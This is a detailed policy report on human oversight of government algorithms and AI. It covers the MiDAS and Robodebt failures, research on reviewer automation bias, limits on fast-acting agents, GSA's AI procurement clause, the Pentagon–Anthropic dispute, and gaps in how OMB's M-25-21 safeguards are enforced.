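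Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes from the research that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifting blame from the agencies and suppliers that chose them to front-line staff. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

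In experiments in the Netherlands, people were no more likely to follow a prediction attributed to an algorithm than one attributed to a human expert, which complicates the claim that people defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to make decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The result held in studies of 605 and 904 people, and then in one of 1,345 civil servants.

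The study of 904 people did find selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a negative prediction about a teacher when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. These experiments are good evidence against a special trust in machines, but they don't show that officials scrutinize advice well, because someone who accepts bad advice equally from software and colleagues would produce the same result.

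The most encouraging study comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score of 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so screeners saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the correct ones. Screeners had changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

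These staff were experienced, had heard or read the allegation, and could look up the family's records themselves. They didn't know that anyone would study their decisions, which makes the results more realistic than those of most experiments. But they still followed some of the wrong scores. The fault produced scattered errors, and a score that is consistently too high for poor families would be much harder to notice, because no single case would look strange.

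Human reviewers may not correct an AI that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among 528 people who screened résumés. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose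 candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Training, which M-25-21 requires, may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All the doctors could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases, but for half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and it doesn't show how untrained doctors would have done.

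Rewarding reviewers for accuracy only partly protects against wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In one study, compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved accuracy, but wrong advice still lowered it. Extra work can also weaken review. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they reported. An agency that requires a written reason only when an investigator rejects a flag creates the same incentive to accept wrong ones.

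Green's conclusion that people cannot do the job is therefore slightly too strong, since the Allegheny screeners partly did it. His proposal is better supported, because results vary so much between settings that an agency can't use any of them to predict how its own reviewers will perform.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and cut about a third of its staff. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes going back six years. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly across all its weeks, so someone who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in March might appear to have hidden March earnings.

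When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the person didn't reply, MiDAS recorded fraud and generated a demand for repayment, with a penalty of up to four times the sum. The state then took money from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only then, after the appeal deadline had passed.

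*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results of the state's own review of cases up to August 2015, when fully automatic fraud findings ended. MiDAS alone decided 40,195 cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

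The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled cases with clearer evidence. Even at 44%, about 9,900 findings that involved a person were false. Staff who saw an income discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire had no more evidence of innocence than the software did. Most cases had no human review, which was a failure of oversight. But treating silence as proof of fraud, spreading wages across weeks and multiplying the debt by up to four were policy choices, and a reviewer who followed the rules would have applied them.

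### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared two databases and did some division, without any machine learning. M-25-21 would not apply to a similar scheme in the United States, because people wrote the scheme's rules.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. If the two did not match and the recipient didn't supply old payslips, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's fortnightly earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 16. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for each fortnight on benefits,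 even though they had truthfully reported earning nothing in that time.

The agency had used averaging before, but staff examined each discrepancy and could ask employers for records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the agency automated that work, it sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Restoring the staff checks would have prevented many false debts, because an employer's records would show the fortnights without work. But the scheme would still have been unlawful. The law based benefits on earnings in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. A reviewer instructed to accept averages would have confirmed the debts.

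Appeals didn't stop Robodebt either. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The agency didn't challenge those rulings or change its method, so the people who appealed won, but it kept sending letters to everyone else. The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court case. The next year it promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Holmes, 2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

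The benefits agency could prevent part of this failure by requiring its appeal officers to report any error likely to recur, and by giving someone the power to suspend the rule or model that caused it. Otherwise, the agency would correct 3,960 flags on appeal each year and produce the same ones again the next.

### Agents that act quickly or irreversibly

People had years to stop MiDAS and Robodebt, but they may have much less time to stop an AI agent. The number of actions an agent completes before a supervisor stops it is roughly its speed multiplied by the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the agent. If an agent closes two claims a second and stopping it takes six minutes, it closes 720 claims first. The agency may be able to reopen those claims, but it could not get back confidential files sent to strangers, and even a one-second response would be too late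 to protect the first file.

Requiring approval for every action would avoid this, but people tire of being asked. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving actions to supervising the agent. That may suit software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it suits payments and medical treatment much less because they are harder to undo.

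For fast or irreversible actions, an agency can rely only on limits it has set in advance, such as narrow permissions, a maximum payment per action or the daily cap on suspensions. A person still exercises judgment, but once for a whole class of actions instead of case by case. Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea to weapons by confining an engagement to a set time and area.

A delay can also give people time to stop an action that can't be undone once it takes effect. If a change of bank details takes effect only after three days, and the agency notifies the claimant through their old contact details, the claimant has a chance to object before any money goes to the new account. Unlike a benefits agency, a missile defence system can't wait three days, so it needs narrower limits and more thorough testing.

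Stopping an agent can do harm. If an agent has cancelled a claimant's old payment but hasn't yet set up the new one, an emergency stop leaves the claimant without a payment. Software can prevent this by treating the two steps as a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. The agency should test the stop switch during tasks, when it is most likely to leave something half done.

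### Designs that improve review

Reviewers often do better if they form a view before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, such as making them decide before the AI's suggestion appeared or wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the designs less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

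Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Lower agreement probably helps the benefits agency overall, because three in four flags are wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with an AI that is right 99% of the time.

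A very accurate AI creates a different problem, because reviewers stop expecting errors. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for a target among other objects missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), several remedies failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people alert during later periods when targets were rare. Airport security services use a related method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them.

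An agency can plant test cases in the same way, by mixing old claims with known answers into the investigators' work. Holding investigators accountable also appears to help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Tracking how often reviewers override the system is cheaper, but careful and random review can produce similar rates. Suppose the benefits agency's investigators clear 60% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the correct ones. They override 15,650 flags, or 48%. Investigators who tossed a coin would override 50%, but they would leave 12,375 honest people flagged and let 4,000 frauds through. A very low rate is more informative. Since about 76% of the flags are wrong, a 5% override rate would mean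 that more than 23,000 wrong flags had survived review. Managers should not make the rate a target, because investigators could meet it by clearing flags at random.

Planted cases can distinguish investigators who check carefully from those who decide at random. If each of nine investigators received 20 planted cases a month, half of them wrongly flagged, the agency would have 1,080 tests a year of whether its staff catch the model's mistakes. It could then estimate the share they catch to within about three percentage points. The test would take about 1,080 hours, or about 7% more work. The cases must look ordinary, and the payment system must ignore the decisions made on them. If the agency runs the test before it lets flags stop payments, and investigators catch only 60% of the wrong flags, it can keep paying claimants until someone has confirmed the evidence with an employer or a bank.

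## What agencies can require of AI suppliers

The benefits agency can plant test cases and cap daily suspensions without outside permission, because it controls its own staff and payment software. It has much less control over a language model it rents. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford figures in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who can inspect it, what the system records and when a new version replaces the old one. An agency can test such a model, log its activity, explain its outputs or keep the same version in use only as far as its contract allows.

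The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this limit with two systems that GAO reviewed. To meet a deadline, it used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans, and could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Another tool assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but FEMA could not share the results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.

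### OMB's purchasing memo

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. Contracts must address the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy, testing, risk management and vendor lock-in, where relying on one supplier makes switching too costly. They must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

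Agencies should work out early whether a system is likely to support a high-impact use, and tell bidders what documentation they will have to provide. A supplier that learns of these requirements after winning the contract can charge extra or refuse. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it should use test data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data the system handles in live use.

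M-25-22 mostly lists subjects for contracts to cover and leaves the wording to each agency. It encourages agencies to test a product before they award the contract, but doesn't require it. An agency with few technical staff may therefore have to negotiate access for testing and notice of changes with a company that knows far more about the product.

### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's central purchasing contracts. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO picked the purchases for variety, so the review can't show how common a problem is across government. The contracts also predate M-25-22, so they can't be used to judge whether that memo works.

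Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department described trouble in six areas: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, getting through slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements, testing, and predicting costs. These problems make each other worse. Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses images to find potential targets, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables that the contracts did not clearly require. They have since been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts.

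Careful purchasing can be slow. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard rules can take two years, by which time newer models will have replaced the one the agency first considered. Prices can also be hard to judge. The Army rejected one proposal to license targeting AI for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

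GAO distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that a supplier drives. An agency that starts from its own needs can plan the purchase and write AI terms to match, but the process is slow. If a supplier offers a new feature, the agency may get it much sooner, but without having set any AI requirements. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. GAO warns that buying without AI terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, a gradual loss of reliability.

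The supplier-driven route is more worrying for high-stakes uses. Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's case-management software adds automatic file summaries in a routine update. Caseworkers could be relying on the summaries within days, before anyone has classified the use, tested it or arranged to keep logs. Because the agency thought it was buying a database, the original contract would probably contain no terms covering these steps.

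GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. Veterans Affairs had retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 without recording what it learned, although it had several other AI purchases with the same purpose. Sharing lessons would help agencies avoid repeating mistakes, but the recommendation does not require them to include any particular protection in a contract.

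### Whom GSA's clause binds

Officials also told GAO that they wanted vetted terms to copy into contracts. GSA issued some on 28 September 2026, in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, which let the agency use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

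The GSA's AI contract clause covers government purchases of chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. Subcontractors must follow it if they handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the model. The clause overrides any conflicting terms in a supplier's terms of service. Without that rule, an employee who clicked "accept" on a login page might appear to agree to weaker terms.

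If the benefits agency orders through GSA, the clause would cover the language model that summarizes files and the agent that answers letters. It would not cover the fraud model, which contains no language model, even though its flags stop payments. M-25-22 still applies to the fraud model, but the agency would have to write the detailed terms itself. It would also have to do so for language models it buys through its own contracts, because GSA's regulation governs the contracts GSA awards. OMB has told agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, so the clause may come to cover a larger share of federal AI.

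### What the clause requires

The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users. The blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. These tests amount to query access to the live system, which may not reveal a hidden trigger. An agency that wants human testers to attack the system should also get explicit permission, because the clause refers to automated assessments and commercial terms often prohibit attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

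Suppliers must report a material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, increases bias or weakens its guardrails within seven calendar days of identifying it. The notice can therefore arrive long after the change took effect. Suppose a supplier updates the summarizing model on the 1st of the month, finds on the 20th that it has become less accurate, and tells the agency on the 27th. At 131 flagged claims per working day, caseworkers could by then have used the worse model on about 2,500 files.

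When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee access, and that the overlap is of little use to a buyer without its own tests ready. Even a prepared agency may struggle to finish testing in time. If the old model omits important evidence from 2% of summaries and the new one from 3%, the agency would need to check roughly 3,800 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could check the old model's summaries in advance, but at 15 minutes each, the new model's would still take 950 hours, or six to seven people working full time for the whole month. A program could check the summaries faster, but only for errors it can detect.

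Neither duty lets an agency keep a model that its developer wants to retire. Many agencies buy through a reseller or integrator, which doesn't control the retirement date either. In that case the contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The notice can be short. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency can reliably keep a model version only if it holds a copy and runs it on computers it controls.

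The logging terms cover some of what an appeal officer would need. The supplier must provide a summary of the system's recorded intermediate steps, the sources it retrieved, which model handled each request and which human reviewers had access. But this applies only "to the extent" that the system performs and records those functions, so the supplier may have little to provide. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract starts, the clause allows best-effort development and a temporary substitute. The summary also can't replace an explanation, since the clause describes it as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

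Wiley reports that the incident term requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. If a summary falsely lists a second job for a claimant, that person could lose their income without any term being violated, and the incident term would not require the contractor to report it. GSA's first draft, from March, would have required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours and preserve evidence for 90 days, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026). An agency that wants to hear about harmful errors should ask for such reports separately and define which errors count.

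The data terms are stronger. Hosting and support companies may see only as much government data as the contract work requires. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. The benefits agency's queries could fall under this definition even with every name removed, because a fraud ring could learn from them which kinds of claim draw attention.

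When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned models and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy but can destroy evidence. If the benefits agency switched suppliers in June without first copying the logs, an appeal officer in September would have no logs to examine. Deleting a fine-tuned model would also make its decisions impossible to replay. The agency should export the records and decide what to preserve before it ends the contract.

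Finally, the government may suspend use of the model "at any time". A June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier satisfactorily addressed the performance issues, so the two sides could have argued over whether the problem was fixed while claimants kept losing money. Ending use permanently may be expensive for the government, because if it terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

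### From the March draft to the final text

The March draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. In the June draft, GSA narrowed the clause to language models, which made it easier for suppliers to follow but left out predictive systems such as the fraud model. As Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes, the March draft also gave the government a licence to use AI for any lawful government purpose, which GSA pulled back from in June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft also removed a term that overrode suppliers' discretionary policies, which had worried companies whose products have built-in safety guardrails.

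Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles". The contractors' association PSC (2026) said the duties passed down to developers of open-weight models would be unworkable. These developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, and may have no dealings with the agency that eventually uses it. In the final clause, GSA tied subcontractors' duties to whether they handle government data. It also exempted fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from the foreign-control requirements that contractors must pass down, but not models for which only the parameters are public.

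Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, collected reactions to the final text. Anex-Ries, the CDT analyst who had criticized OPM's hiring memo, called it a significant improvement. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. A July 2025 executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow those principles, and suppliers must provide related documentation on request.

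The remaining worry is mostly political. The government reserves the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness and safety, and for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and fears officials could use it to reject suppliers whose content they dislike. Anex-Ries thinks the shorter text leaves less room for such pressure, though some remains. The power to suspend a model at any time adds to the risk. It lets an official protect claimants from a failing model without having to prove fault, but also threaten a supplier without giving a reason.

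### The Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA published its March draft soon after a public dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the government uses a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Agreements of this type generally fall outside the acquisition regulations, which gives both sides more freedom to negotiate. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes" and refused any restrictions. The government then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows it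 to exclude a supplier from its contracts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

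Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered records, many of them lawfully available, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, a supplier's limits are a safeguard because the law leaves gaps. The public rules do leave such gaps, since Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons and NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but does not rule out any lawful kind. A developer may also know more than its customer about where a model fails.

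Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that no company should dictate operational decisions. Unlike a company's executives, commanders answer to elected leaders. In a crisis, the two sides might also disagree about whether a particular data search counted as mass surveillance under the contract. If the supplier could change or withdraw the model during that dispute, troops might lose a tool they depended on.

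That last danger is real, but it comes from the supplier's technical control over the model, which exists with or without written limits. A company that accepted every lawful use could still release a faulty update, and an attacker who broke into its systems could alter the model. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by running a fixed copy on its own computers and testing each update before installing it. If the majority's reasoning applied to every supplier able to influence its models, it would cover much of the industry. The government has a better argument on who should decide how the military uses AI. That argument is a reason to reject the contract terms and buy elsewhere, but it doesn't by itself show that the company is a security threat.

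Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes the decision as resting on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and suggests it may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would weaken oversight, because outsiders often can't see the contract terms or how the military uses a model.

Even if the Pentagon had given Anthropic the assurances it wanted, they would have protected the public only while the Pentagon used Claude. On a closed military network, the company might have been unable to see whether anyone was breaking them, and the department could have bought a model from a competitor that asked for no limits. A statute could bind the Pentagon regardless of which model it bought.

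## Who enforces the safeguards and what follows a breach

Suppose the benefits agency accepts that its fraud model is high-impact, then switches it on without testing and suspends payment on every flag. It would wrongly stop payments to about 99 honest people every working day. Vought writes that if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The agency would have to stop acting on the model's flags and go back to selecting claims some other way.

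M-25-21 sets no deadline for agencies to switch off a non-compliant system, names no outside body to verify that they have done so, and specifies no penalty if they haven't.

### Who would know

The staff who launched the model would know that nobody had tested it. An independent reviewer should also notice, because M-25-21 requires one to examine the impact assessment before an official accepts the risk. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the only requirement for independence is that they did not help develop the system.

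OMB would probably be the first body outside the agency to learn of the breach, through the yearly inventory. For fully deployed high-impact uses, OMB asks whether the agency has conducted pre-deployment testing. The agency picks an answer from a list and does not have to attach the test report. If the agency launched the model the day after filing its inventory, it might not have to answer for almost a year, by which time the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 24,750 honest claims. OMB can ask sooner, since agencies must be ready to report on request or in "periodic accountability reviews", but M-25-21 does not set how often those reviews happen.

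OMB bars agencies from withholding an AI use from the public inventory to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error. An agency that answered honestly would therefore publish its own breach. An official who knowingly answered "yes" when there had been no test could be committing a crime under the general federal law on false statements, so an official who wanted to avoid the question would be safer leaving it blank or answering "in progress".

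Claimants are badly placed to find out, because the agency need not tell them that a model flagged their claim.

### What happened after the April deadline

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the most detailed account of the answers.

Some agencies reported stopping uses. The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that fell short, but named none. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them from deployed back to pre-deployment. NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot, although its spokesperson said the department had decommissioned none. These are all the agencies' own accounts, and no outside body is known to have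 ordered any of the changes. A change from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" in a spreadsheet is also weak evidence that staff stopped using a tool.

The Energy Department instead relabeled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, as not high-impact. It also had one of the few waivers in the inventories, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. But the department listed that tool as not high-impact, and tools with that label don't need a waiver.

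The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came closest to the hypothetical breach. After the deadline, its updated inventory showed one deployed high-impact use that had not yet met all the requirements. The EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses and would take any necessary corrective action. M-25-21 required it to stop the use in the meantime unless it had a waiver. FedScoop does not report that the EPA stopped the use, or that OMB told it to.

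The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted an update nor replied. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings said the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had a year's notice.

### What the 85% figure measures

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk mitigation.

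The 85% figure comes from what agencies wrote in their inventories, and Brookings did not inspect any systems, so it does not show that 85% of uses ran without safeguards. A missing answer to any one of the form's nine risk questions is enough to put a use in the 85%. If agencies had answered each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.8^9, or about 13%, of uses would have had a full set of answers. Brookings also counts a safeguard marked "in process" as missing if the system is already in use. This is reasonable, because M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, but it means the 85% includes both uses with blank answers and uses whose agencies reported unfinished work.

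The figure may also be out of date. Brookings published it on 15 April, around the time Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. If Brookings used the version before that update, the share will have fallen since.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public database rebuilt from OMB's file in August, breaks down the answers for all 445 high-impact uses:

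| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

AI Analytics rightly treats a blank as "not stated", not as "no". Many are probably legitimate, since the 445 include pilots and planned systems that do not have to answer. The number of blanks is almost the same in every row, so agencies seem to have skipped the whole set of questions for some systems rather than only the awkward ones.

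Agencies reported completed testing for only 45 of the 127 uses with an answer about testing in the inventory. For any of the other 82 in full use after 3 April, the lack of completed testing would be an admitted breach. The inventory doesn't show how many were, and agencies may have answered in January, when they still had time to comply. Determining how many systems broke the rule would therefore require the test reports.

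### The 206 extensions of 2024

From 1 December 2024, the earlier policy, M-24-10, also required agencies to stop using AI that lacked the mandatory safeguards. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reports that 206 uses affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year. The council, a group of federal technology chiefs, counted 227 such uses at the time, so about 91% received extensions. Brookings counts 351 in the fuller inventory OMB published later, which would lower the share to about 59% if the number of extensions stayed the same.

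Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and impact assessments. OMB considered why the agency had missed the deadline, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical services. Refusing an extension could have taken a working medical tool away from patients. But Vought replaced the policy in April 2025 and gave agencies another year, so a system that missed the first deadline could run for 16 months without the full set of safeguards and still comply with both memos.

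M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, so an agency that needs more time has to use a waiver. OMB used to decide whether an agency that missed the deadline could keep using the AI. Now the agency decides and then reports to OMB.

### What each enforcer can do

If somebody did discover that the benefits agency had skipped testing, several officials and institutions could act, with very different powers.

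| | Can it get the agency's records? | Can it have the model switched off? | Can it impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency head** | Yes | Yes | Can discipline staff |
| **Chief AI officer** | Yes | Depends on the authority the agency head has given | No, but can revoke a waiver |
| **OMB** | Yes, on request | Indirectly, through the budget | Can restrict technology funds |
| **Inspector general** | Yes | No | No, but can refer crimes to prosecutors |
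| **GAO** | Yes, but may have to sue | No | No |
| **Congress** | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by law or by refusing money | Can cut funds or write penalties into law |
| **Courts** | Yes, during a lawsuit | Yes, if the agency has broken the law | Can hold officials in contempt if they defy an order |

### The chief AI officer and OMB

Vought's memo M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible for "overseeing agency compliance", and also tells agencies to appoint one to "champion" their AI goals. These jobs conflict when a popular system fails a requirement. Shutting down the fraud model would end a project that the agency may have announced as a success, and the chief AI officer can keep it running by writing a waiver. At larger agencies, a governance board chaired by the deputy head of the agency includes the privacy, civil rights and legal offices. But the chief AI officer is the board's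 vice-chair, and the memo gives those offices no veto.

Departments can also narrow the role of the other offices. Under the Homeland Security directive that lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, the chief privacy officer must now ensure that AI "complies" with privacy protections, rather than that it "does not erode" them, according to FedScoop. The new wording gives the privacy officer less ground to object to a system that is lawful but intrusive.

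OMB has more power than M-25-21 suggests. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets it reduce or restrict an agency's technology funds to enforce accountability. There is no public sign that OMB has used this power over a missing AI safeguard, even though the gaps are visible in a file it publishes. OMB also tolerates contradictions in that file. Brookings found that two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact.

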